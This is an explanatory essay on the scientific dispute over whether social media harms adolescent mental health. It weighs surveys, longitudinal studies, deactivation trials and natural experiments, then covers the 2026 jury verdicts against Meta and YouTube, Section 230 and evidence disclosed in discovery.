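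## The dispute over social media and adolescent mental health

Researchers disagree even more sharply about social media's effects on teenagers than about its effects on politics. Depression, anxiety and self-harm among adolescents rose in the United States and several other Western countries during the 2010s, just as smartphones made social media available all day. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in the bestseller *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that this constant access helped cause the rise. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in a *Nature* review of the book that the research did not support his case. Governments have acted despite the disagreement, and Australia now bars under-16s from the main platforms.

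### Two questions and a standard of proof

The two sides are often answering different questions. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) distinguish a "product safety question" from a "historical trends question". The first is whether ordinary use today puts a teenager at substantially higher risk of depression and anxiety, or regularly exposes them to direct harms such as cyberbullying and sexual extortion. The second is whether the spread of always-available social media in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness that followed. Social media could be unsafe without having caused that rise. Fourteen British scholars similarly distinguish effects on individuals from effects on populations in *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, a review for the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), and warn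 that public debate often conflates the two.

Haidt and Rausch answer yes to both questions and openly argue for the prosecution. They ask readers to apply the civil standard of proof, more likely true than not, instead of the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt. They reason that restricting a safe product would do less harm than ignoring a dangerous one. In the first case, children wait until 16 for an account, while in the second, millions of children may become ill.

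This reasoning can be made exact. Let *p* be the probability that the platforms are unsafe, *W* the cost of restricting them wrongly and *I* the cost of ignoring a real danger. Restriction is the better bet when

$$p \cdot I > (1-p) \cdot W \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{W}{W+I}$$

The civil standard of 50% is appropriate when acting on a false alarm and ignoring a real danger are equally harmful. If ignoring a real danger is four times as harmful, a probability of 20% is enough to act. Haidt and Rausch's view of these harms therefore supports a lower standard than the one they ask for, and they note that parents and legislators often use a lower one. Odgers disputes their view of the harms as well as the evidence. She argues that bans take away places where teenagers see friends and, too often, escape adults who are harming them. People who interpret every study the same way could therefore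 still disagree about a ban.

### What teenagers say, and what Instagram asked them

Haidt and Rausch present seven lines of evidence. The first three, which they call testimony, are what young people say about their own experience, what parents, teachers and clinicians observe, and what employees at Meta, TikTok and Snap wrote in internal documents, many of which emerged in court. The other four are kinds of academic study: surveys taken at a single point in time, studies that follow the same people over time, experiments in which people reduce their social media use, and natural experiments.

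In surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 25% of teenage girls and 14% of boys said social media harmed their mental health, and half of the girls said it harmed their sleep. But about three-quarters of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel they had people to support them in tough times, though only 10% thought it improved their mental health. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 27 by Haidt, Rausch and the Harris Poll, 47% wished TikTok had never been invented, 34% wished the same of Instagram and 15% of YouTube. School principals were more pessimistic. In a survey of 559 American principals, 42% firmly believed that smartphones and social media were major causes of worsening mental health among students.

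Reports from teenagers, parents and teachers are better evidence for some harms than for others. Haidt and Rausch compare social media to a food allergy, whose cause people can identify because the reaction comes within minutes and happens repeatedly. The comparison supports trusting what teenagers say about harassment or a sleepless night. It is weaker for depression that builds up over years, and parents and teachers who have read a decade of alarming headlines may see harm because they expect it.

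The most quoted testimony comes from Instagram's own research. One internal study, among the documents that Haugen copied, covered Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Researchers asked teenagers who reported recent problems, such as loneliness or poor body image, whether Instagram made each problem better or worse or had no effect. Among girls who reported a body image problem, about a third said Instagram made it worse and 22% said it made it better. Newspapers often reported this as a third of all teenage girls. Meta replied, correctly, that the figure covered only girls who already had the problem. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems listed, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. If half of all girls had trouble with body image, the figure would mean one girl in six, still a large number. In the company's interviews, teenagers also blamed Instagram,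 unprompted, for rising anxiety and depression.

In a second survey, in December 2020, 50,590 users in ten countries reported how often they saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies. Among teenage girls, 37% answered "often" or "always", compared with 26% of users overall. Arturo Béjar, who later became a whistleblower, led a third survey, in which more than 200,000 users answered questions about bad experiences in the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram and 28% said they had witnessed bullying.

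Béjar's questions give the firmest evidence because they were about whether something happened in a particular week. Teenagers in the body-image study had to judge a cause, and a teenager cannot observe how she would have felt without Instagram. Haidt and Rausch stretch Béjar's figure by applying it to an estimated 39 million American users aged 10 to 19, from which they get 5.7 million victims a week. Thirteen per cent of 39 million is about 5.1 million, and a rate for Instagram users aged 13 to 15 around the world may not hold for 19-year-old Americans. Even a figure several times smaller would be a serious problem, though. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that direct harms reach millions, and the scientific dispute is mostly about depression and anxiety.

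### Is the link tiny, or does it double the risk?

Cross-sectional studies survey people once and compare the mental health of light and heavy social media users. Thousands exist, and most find that heavy users are worse off. One group of researchers has described the link as trivial, while another, looking at similar data, has described it as alarming.

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, tried to measure the link between adolescents' technology use and their well-being in a way that didn't depend on the analyst's choices. A large survey offers many measures of technology use, many measures of well-being and many possible adjustments for things like family income. With enough respondents, almost any combination gives a statistically significant result. Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, which runs the whole range of defensible combinations and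 examines the spread of results. Their three surveys covered 355,358 adolescents, according to Orben's thesis chapter *Improving Transparency*. The link was negative but explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, a figure the University of Oxford used in its headline, *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019). In the same data, regularly eating potatoes had a nearly as negative link with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one. Orben and Przybylski concluded that the association between technology use and well-being was too small to justify a change of policy.

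Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University who often works with Haidt, led the reply to Orben and Przybylski. They had measured the use of digital technology in general, and their well-being scales included questions about whether a child was restless or shared toys. In 2022, Twenge and colleagues re-ran the analysis for social media alone, using only anxiety and depression, which psychologists call internalising symptoms. The typical association was about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect one. The figure for girls corresponds to 4% of the variation in their symptoms (−0.20 squared), ten times Orben and Przybylski's maximum.

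Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies in 2022 and found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and an overall measure of well-being. The correlation was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Twenge argues in *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* that several studies with small results had counted television, which cannot explain these increases because teenagers have been watching less of it since 2010.

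A correlation of 0.13 sounds negligible, but it can coexist with a doubled risk. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, 250 are heavy users of social media. Of these, 50 are depressed (20%), compared with 75 of the other 750 (10%), so heavy users have twice the risk. Yet the correlation between heavy use and depression is 0.13, which means heavy use explains only 1.7% of the variation in depression. Of the 250 heavy users, 200 are not depressed, and 75 of the 125 depressed pupils are not heavy users.

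Real data show a similar pattern. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. For girls the ratio was 2.65, about the same as for girls who slept less than seven hours. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism of another paper by Orben and Przybylski, which relied on time diaries. They argue that a single linear correlation hides a curve in which light users do best and risk rises among heavy users.

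Twenge's side has the stronger argument about the size of the association, because averaging over television, toys and boys is a poor test of a hypothesis about social media, depression and girls. But Orben and Przybylski's worry about analysts choosing their results still applies, since a researcher who can choose the group and the outcome can nearly always find a larger association.

Measurements of time spent on social media are also unreliable, because most studies ask people to estimate their own hours and people do this badly. The Wellbeing Research Centre (2026) at Oxford quotes an average of 2.5 hours a day for adolescents, while Haidt and Rausch use nearly five for Americans. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, cautioned that even the small effects researchers find depend heavily on such estimates. Random errors would make a real link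 look weaker than it is, but the link would look stronger if depressed teenagers overestimate their hours, perhaps because they feel guilty about them.

### Which comes first

Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones, so researchers follow the same people over time to check whether social media use predicts later mental health or mental health predicts later use. Odgers wrote in *Nature* that when such studies find a link, it is because young people who already have problems use platforms more, or differently.

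Haidt and Rausch checked the three studies she cited. They write that one measured emailing and direct messages instead of time on social media, and that another mixed age groups and types of screen use and found no path from distress to social media use. The third found that depressed girls later used social media more, but they read it as also showing an effect in the other direction. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, reviews six longitudinal studies and starts from the same disagreement.

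Recent studies mostly find that social media use weakly predicts later mental health symptoms. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 children from Melbourne schools with yearly surveys. Among adolescents who used social media for more than two hours a day, about six more in every hundred had high depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than one hour (95% interval, about three to ten). The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. In *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, which draws on the SCAMP study of London schoolchildren, the link with depressive symptoms was stronger in girls and persisted after adjustment for sleep. But another large study found that use did not predict later symptoms in boys or girls. Haidt and Rausch, who were finishing their chapter when it was published,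 report it in an endnote and have asked for the data.

Social media use that precedes depression does not necessarily cause it. A girl who falls out with her friends may spend the next month on her phone and be depressed a year later because of the quarrel. Researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and few surveys record quarrels. *Stop blaming the phone*, UC Irvine's summary of a talk Odgers gave in April 2026, reports her view that longitudinal studies do not show social media to be a "major cause" of symptoms. Part of the dispute is over what counts as "major", since six extra cases per hundred might or might not qualify.

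### Experiments in cutting down

Random assignment spreads events that could affect mood, such as a quarrel, evenly between the groups. In a typical trial, researchers ask some participants to quit or limit social media for a few days or weeks and compare them with people who carry on as usual. In one trial of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, researchers limited half to an hour a day for three weeks. Depression, anxiety and sleep improved in that half relative to the rest.

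Several meta-analyses have combined the results of such trials, and they disagree. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 trials and concluded that they undermine the claim that cutting down on social media helps. Johannes Thrul and colleagues then split Ferguson's studies by how long they lasted. Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants and reported clear benefits, while Laura Lemahieu and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. The largest test is the 2020 deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues, who published its results on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety in 2025.

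| Analysis | What it covers | Improvement, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 studies, all outcomes together | 0.088 (interval −0.018 to 0.197) |
| Thrul and colleagues | Ferguson's studies lasting under a week | −0.175 (worse) |
| Thrul and colleagues | Ferguson's studies lasting longer | 0.156 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Depression | 0.19 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Anxiety | 0.28 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Well-being | 0.22 |
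| Allcott and colleagues | Six weeks off Facebook | 0.060 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Six weeks off Instagram | 0.041 |

Haidt and Rausch attribute the pattern to withdrawal. They argue that people who quit for a day or two feel irritable, so very short trials make social media look good, and pooling them with longer trials hides the benefit of quitting. They also think the trials should be judged on depression and anxiety, the harms in dispute. The Happier Lives Institute, a charity that compares ways of improving well-being, disagrees with this second point in *What are the Top 10 happiest countries in 2026?* (2026). It treats all measures of mental well-being as comparably informative, so it would keep Lemahieu's null result, and it finds that the trials suggest a benefit but are not conclusive.

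The withdrawal theory is plausible, but the biggest trial does not support it well. If benefits appear once withdrawal has passed, they should be clear after six weeks, but the effects in that trial were all less than a third of Burnell's. Burnell's larger effects may be due to small trials. Those trials had about 170 participants on average, or 85 per group, and by the 16/*d*² rule a simple comparison of that size can reliably detect only an effect above 0.43 SD. Small trials that happen to find a large effect are easier to publish, which inflates the pooled average. Burnell's anxiety figure also depends heavily on which trials are included, since removing problem studies changed it from 0.17 to 0.28.

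On the other side, Allcott's participants were adults, many of them middle-aged. The comparison group had also taken a week off, and those who left Facebook spent some of the freed time on other apps. An exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for much of the Instagram effect, as Haidt would expect. A 2020 Meta trial, described in court documents, also found lower depression and anxiety among people who stopped using Facebook for a week.

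Which figure is right matters for policy. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which scores below 41 suggest depression. About 7.7% of people score below 41. Haidt and Rausch predict that cutting down for two weeks would raise everyone's score by 0.22 SD, which would reduce that share by about a third, to 5.0%. With Allcott's 0.06 SD for Facebook, the share would drop by only about a tenth, to 6.8%. Both calculations assume that everybody benefits equally and that the gain lasts.

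Trials cannot hide from participants what they have given up, so people who expect to feel better without Instagram may say that they do. *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth*, a 2026 review that Odgers co-wrote, found that experiments on restricting social media had left out almost all the young people whom bans would cover. Some of its authors declare ties to the industry, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*, and Odgers sits on a YouTube advisory committee on families. Haidt has a bestselling book to defend. These interests are relevant to readers but do not show that either side's argument is wrong.

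### Facebook's arrival on campus

A trial that takes one student off Instagram while her friends stay on it misses any system-wide effect, and could even show harm from quitting because she loses touch with them. A study led by Leonardo Bursztyn suggests how much it matters whether others stay on. American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When asked to suppose that most others on campus would quit too, they were on average willing to pay for this to happen. The Happier Lives Institute notes that nobody has yet replicated the study.

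The best evidence on whole communities comes from Facebook's first years. Between 2004 and 2006 the company opened the site to American colleges in stages. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' answers to a health survey before and after Facebook reached each college. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at colleges still without the site:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{with Facebook}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{not yet}}$$

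The first bracket contains Facebook's effect plus other nationwide changes affecting students, and the second contains only those changes, so subtracting the second leaves Facebook's effect. The subtraction also removes permanent differences between colleges, which matters because Facebook started with elite ones. The method fails if mental health at the early colleges was already following a different trend from that at later ones, which researchers can check only for the years before the launch.

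One study found that mental health worsened by about 0.09 standard deviations on campuses where Facebook arrived, probably because students compared themselves unfavourably with one another. The Happier Lives Institute considers it the strongest study against social media, and notes that the effect is the same size as the one it found for cash transfers to people in extreme poverty. Because Facebook reached whole campuses at once, the estimate includes effects on students who never opened an account.

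Other natural experiments use the spread of fast internet. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain, England and the United States in which young people's mental health worsened where broadband arrived, often most for girls. They found one study with the opposite result, in which American broadband between 2000 and 2008 improved well-being and reduced suicides, apparently by creating jobs. Broadband brings games, pornography, news and homework help along with social media, so these studies are better evidence about internet use in general than about Instagram.

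### Did social media cause the rise?

Haidt and Rausch argue that if the products harm millions of teenagers, that harm is itself a change in the population, which makes it likelier that social media contributed substantially to the rise. The same bell-curve arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much of the rise the measured effects could explain. In the US government's household survey, the share of adolescents with a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% in 2010 to about 16% in 2019. If social media had lowered everyone's mental health by 0.09 SD, as on the campuses, the share would have risen from 8% to about 9.4%, which is less than a fifth of the actual increase. Burnell's 0.22 SD for well-being would explain nearly half, and Allcott's 0.06 SD about a tenth.

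Haidt and Rausch have two reasons to expect larger effects. Social media may have changed friendship for everyone, so that teenagers spend less time together in person. It may also do the most damage during puberty, while most experiments recruit adults. Both hypotheses are reasonable, and the Melbourne result for 12- and 13-year-olds gives the second some support. But their answer to the historical question still depends on effects that nobody has measured directly.

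Odgers accepts that American teenagers are struggling but gives another explanation. She says the mental health of caregivers is "by far the strongest predictor" of children's mental health. Between 1999 and 2020, 1.2 million American children lost a parent to drugs or firearms, and the rate at which children lost a parent to an overdose doubled between 2011 and 2021. She also notes that teenage violence, drinking and pregnancy have fallen to record lows, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline among teenagers. In a 2024 article for *The Atlantic*, *The Panic Over Smartphones Doesn't Help Teens*, she warned that a focus on social media may leave the real causes unaddressed. Haidt's best reply is that American overdoses cannot easily explain rising distress in other countries.

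The international evidence is mixed. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *World Happiness Report 2026*, which also includes Haidt and Rausch's chapter, use surveys by the polling company Gallup to compare 2006–2010 with recent years. Young people's ratings of their lives fell both absolutely and relative to older adults only in Western Europe and in a group made up of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the other eight regions, which have about 90% of the world's population, the youngest group did better on at least one of those comparisons. Social media is popular there too. Latin American countries combine heavy use with high youth well-being, and in the Middle East and North Africa youth well-being has not fallen despite some of the heaviest use in the world.

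Haidt and Rausch instead cite the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. Life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries between 2015 and 2018, and loneliness at school rose in nearly every country with data between 2012 and 2018. The PISA and Gallup figures cover different ages, questions and years, so both may be accurate. But the PISA decline in life satisfaction was measured over three years, while the Gallup comparison covers about fifteen.

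If social media were the main cause everywhere, its effects should follow its use more closely than they do. Defenders of Haidt can reply that the harm depends on the society. In the 2022 PISA survey, girls in Western Europe who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower, out of ten, than those who used it for less than one, nearly twice the gap for girls elsewhere. Among boys, the heaviest users in Western Europe scored nearly half a point below the lightest, while in the remaining 35 countries the two groups hardly differed. The reply fits these data, but it also means that something about those societies contributes to the harm. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, life satisfaction was linked four times as strongly to a sense of belonging at school as to social media use. Across all 47 countries, the link with belonging was six times as strong.

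Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy social media use is an important part of the explanation in some countries. Their chapter on international trends is more cautious, and states that the stronger links in English-speaking countries and Western Europe do not account for the large falls there.

### Three official reports with four studies in common

Politicians who can't follow the research rely on official summaries, which also disagree. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that there was not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for young people, and urged policies to limit access. The American Psychological Association judged it not inherently beneficial or harmful. The National Academies of Sciences, which advise the American government, found that the research "did not support the conclusion" that social media changes adolescent health at the population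 level. They thought it could harm or help individuals, and cautioned against strict age limits.

*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026), another chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, compared the journal articles cited in the three reports. Of the 617 different articles cited, only four, or less than 1%, appeared in all three reports. That percentage is slightly unfair because the National Academies cited 527 articles and the Surgeon General only 64, so the overlap could not have exceeded about 10% even if the other reports had cited everything on the Surgeon General's list. The four shared articles make up 6% of that list, which is still low for three bodies that answered the same question within about 18 months.

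All three reports cited similar kinds of research. Of the 355 articles that dealt mainly with social media, only 17% used methods that could plausibly show cause and effect. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski used AI to classify the articles from their abstracts, so individual labels may be wrong. They conclude that the disagreement came mainly from how each organisation interpreted and presented the research. Some of the interpretation was careless. The American Psychological Association claimed that endless scrolling is especially risky for young people, and cited a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media. A fifth of the association's academic citations were to work by members of its own advisory panel.

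Przybylski has taken a side in the wider dispute, and when he published the 0.4% result he declared that he had advised Facebook and Google without pay. But anyone can check the count of shared articles. The reports also conflict less than they appear to. The Surgeon General asked for proof of safety, while the National Academies looked for proof of harm across a population, and the research is too inconclusive to provide either. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg cited the National Academies to the Senate as if it had cleared his products. Haidt and Rausch rightly object that its conclusion concerned the historical question, and that a chapter of its report describes harms to individuals.

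### Hours of use are not evidence about ranking

Nearly all of this research measures time spent. Among the 355 articles, 82% studied social media or screen time in general without naming a platform, and many of them could have included television or games. An hour on social media might be spent messaging a friend, watching videos chosen by a ranking algorithm, or quarrelling in a group chat. A trial that takes all of these away cannot show which one caused the harm.

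The campus study provides the best causal evidence that social media harms young people's mental health, but that evidence comes almost entirely from before Facebook had a feed, let alone one optimized for engagement. Facebook reached those colleges between 2004 and 2006, and the News Feed did not launch until September 2006. Students could compare themselves with their classmates by browsing profiles. Ranking may since have made such comparison worse by pushing the most admired photographs to the top, but the study cannot show that.

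A few findings distinguish between kinds of platform. In Latin America, using platforms built for keeping in touch is clearly linked to greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms driven by algorithmically chosen content tends to be linked to lower happiness. In the Middle East and North Africa, the most problematic platforms are those where people mainly watch visual content, often from influencers. These are correlations, and the two kinds of platform differ in much besides ranking, including who uses them and why. For example, lonely teenagers have fewer people to message and more time to watch videos.

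Direct tests of ranking have found little so far. Neither Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people nor the experiment by Stray and colleagues detected an effect on well-being, but those studies tested particular changes, not engagement ranking as a whole. To isolate the algorithm, researchers would have to give teenagers the same apps for the same hours and vary only how the feed chooses posts, which outside researchers struggle to do. Smithsonian magazine's *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution* calls both the algorithms and what they deliver to teenagers "frustratingly opaque", and quotes Odgers as saying the question should now be how to design these spaces to be safe.

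## The 2026 jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube

American courts began to try claims that social media had harmed particular teenagers while researchers were still arguing about whether it harms teenagers in general. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state law by endangering children. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to one young woman. Thousands of similar lawsuits were pending. Until recently judges would probably have dismissed most of them at the start, because federal law protects websites from liability for what their users post.

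### How plaintiffs got round Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but not the site. Judges read this protection broadly, and in 2019 a federal appeals court held that it covered Facebook's recommendation algorithms. This made it hard for parents to sue over a daughter's depression that they blamed on Instagram, because any harm that reached her through posts looked like harm from other users' content.

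Their lawyers responded by treating the app as a defective product. They argued that companies had carelessly designed features that were dangerous whatever the posts contained, and had failed to warn families of dangers they knew about. Both claims concern the company's own conduct. An important precedent came in 2021, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Snap had built the filter itself, so the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.

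An endless feed is harder to treat as a design defect than a speed filter, because its appeal depends on the posts in it. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects, and so gutted Section 230 without a vote in Congress. The best answer is that a company could make its feed finite without removing or reading any posts.

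Judges have disagreed about which claims Section 230 bars. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, ruled in 2023 that it barred claims about endless feeds and about algorithms that promote addictive use, but not claims about weak parental controls or filters that alter a user's appearance. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, let claims about endless feeds go to trial.

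In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, allowed a mother to sue TikTok, which had recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. According to Mass Law Blog, the court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. But if ranking is the company's own speech, the company can claim First Amendment protection instead. Suing over the ranking formula itself is therefore still legally risky, even though researchers have studied it more than any other part of the product.

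### The case of K.G.M.

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) describes the evidence and the verdict.

Her lawyers, led by Mark Lanier, emphasised three features, none of them a ranking weight, that they said were built to "hook" young users: endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications. Because of Section 230, jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen. The defendants' lawyers objected repeatedly during the five-week trial that questions were straying into content.

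One dispute was whether people can be addicted to social media. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction, testified for Kaley that social media can act like a drug and that young people are especially vulnerable. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished "problematic use" from clinical addiction. His distinction has some support in psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, which lists gambling disorder but not social media addiction. The jury did not need a diagnosis, though, because a habit can harm someone without being a recognized disorder.

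The other dispute was over Kaley herself. Meta's lawyers blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's lawyers compared the service to television and said she had averaged about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. That figure helps YouTube less than it seems to, because Shorts launched in 2020, when Kaley was about 14, and her complaint went back to age six.

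Under California law, Kaley had to show that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm, but not that it was the only cause. The state's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. A bad home life and a badly designed app can both qualify. She had to meet only the civil standard of proof.

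Jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours. Ten of the twelve sided with Kaley and two consistently disagreed; California requires only nine votes in a civil case. The jury found that both companies were negligent, knew or should have known that their platforms were dangerous to minors, and failed to give adequate warning. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, which pay for the harm itself, and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%.

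The jury then added $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence for that finding, a higher standard than for the rest of the case. The punitive award therefore reflects how the jurors judged the companies' knowledge and motives, where the internal documents were strongest, and is not further evidence that the apps made Kaley ill.

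Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June and again rejected their Section 230 defence, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The companies' best chance is probably to challenge the ruling on Section 230, because appeal judges decide for themselves how far that law reaches but rarely second-guess a jury on facts such as what harmed Kaley.

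### Harm to one person and harm to a population

A Meta spokesperson said after the verdict that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Techdirt goes further, arguing that the verdicts depend on a scientific claim that experts keep rejecting. But a jury can reasonably find that a product harmed one person while scientists disagree about whether it harms people on average.

Lawyers in cases about drugs and chemicals distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause an illness at all, from specific causation, whether it caused this person's illness. Population studies bear on the specific question only through a rough calculation. If users of a product have *R* times the risk that non-users have, then the chance that the product was responsible for a given user's illness is

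$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

If use doubles the risk, half of the users who fall ill would have done so anyway, so the chance that use caused any one user's illness is 50%. Some American courts have treated a doubled risk as roughly enough to show from statistics alone that causation is more likely than not.

Research on social media gives estimates both above and below the 50% probability of causation that a plaintiff needs. Among 14-year-old British girls, the heaviest users had 2.65 times the lightest users' risk of depression. If social media caused all of the extra risk, the probability that it caused a heavy user's depression would be 62%. But some of those girls may have used their phones more because they were already unhappy. If social media caused only half of the extra risk, the probability is 45%, and the plaintiff loses. The effect of Facebook's arrival on American campuses would imply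 a rise in depression from 8% to 9.4%, which gives a probability of only 15%, although that is an average over heavy users, light users and students without an account.

A jury has more evidence than a statistic about heavy users. It hears when the plaintiff started using social media, what else was happening in her life, and whether she got worse as her use increased. Kaley also claimed that social media had exacerbated her struggles. The formula counts only people who would otherwise have been well, so it does not count harm to someone who would have been depressed anyway, but less severely. That person can still win under the substantial-factor test.

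Conversely, even many genuine victims may barely affect an average. About 21 million Americans are aged 13 to 17. If social media had made 6,000 of them worse by a full standard deviation, a serious decline, and had not affected the rest, the average would fall by 0.0003 SD. No study of the kind described so far could detect that. Plaintiffs are also far from a random sample of users, since people sue because something has gone badly wrong.

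Techdirt's objection would hold if social media could not harm anyone's mental health, because then no plaintiff's personal history could justify the verdict. Few researchers claim that, and even the National Academies of Sciences accepted that social media could harm individuals.

Still, the jurors could not know how Kaley would have turned out without Instagram, and a vivid account of a childhood spent online can make one cause seem more important than it was. They heard one case, with no comparison group, and two of them were not persuaded. The verdict is better evidence of what Meta and Google knew than of how many other teenagers they have harmed.

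### New Mexico's different route

New Mexico accused Meta of knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Because the state alleged unlawful business practices, its lawyers did not have to prove that any particular person had become depressed, and the case focused more on Meta's conduct and public statements than on the cause of an illness.

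The jury reached the $375 million penalty by finding thousands of violations, each of which carried its own penalty. State law allows up to $5,000 for a wilful violation, so a $375 million total requires at least 75,000 of them. One jury could therefore award more than sixty times as much as the other without finding sixty times as much harm.

In August, after a second phase of the trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and ordered warnings on the platforms and restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal. A New Mexico judge later ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case, which was about Meta misleading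 people over the use of their data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, not about design or mental health.

### What discovery brought out

In discovery, the companies had to hand over evidence that no outside researcher could have obtained. The most important example is Project Mercury, an internal experiment that lawyers for American school districts described in a November 2025 court filing, the details of which Reuters reported.

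In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. According to an internal summary, people who stopped using it for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". The lawyers said Meta then cancelled further work and attributed the results to the "existing media narrative" about the company, meaning that bad publicity had influenced participants' answers. But one researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

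Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them would feel better after leaving it, whatever its actual effect on them. The criticism is legitimate, but it applies to every deactivation trial, including the much larger one that Meta ran with Allcott and colleagues in the same year, which also found a small improvement in emotional state.

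The two studies found effects in the same direction, so Project Mercury was probably right about the direction. But the summary doesn't give the size of the effect, and a week without Facebook is weak evidence about teenagers on Instagram. Meta's conduct afterwards is the damaging part. If it thought the method was flawed, it had the users and money to run a better study. The lawyers also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Outsiders had to wait five years to read about the experiment and judge Meta's criticism of it.

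The same filing quotes Meta employees who joked that Instagram was a drug and that they were "basically pushers". Meta accused the lawyers of cherry-picking quotations, the same complaint it had made about the papers that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. The complaint has the same merit here, because plaintiffs' lawyers choose documents to win. But in a lawsuit the company can present its own documents and witnesses to the jury. Zuckerberg and Mosseri both testified in Los Angeles.

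### Why the companies could not appeal before trial

Discovery of this kind depends on whether a case survives the first attempt to dismiss it. Meta and TikTok tried to appeal the federal cases to the Ninth Circuit before trial, arguing that Section 230 protected them from being sued at all. Ordinarily a party can appeal only after the case ends, but American courts make an exception for a right not to stand trial, because a trial would destroy that right.

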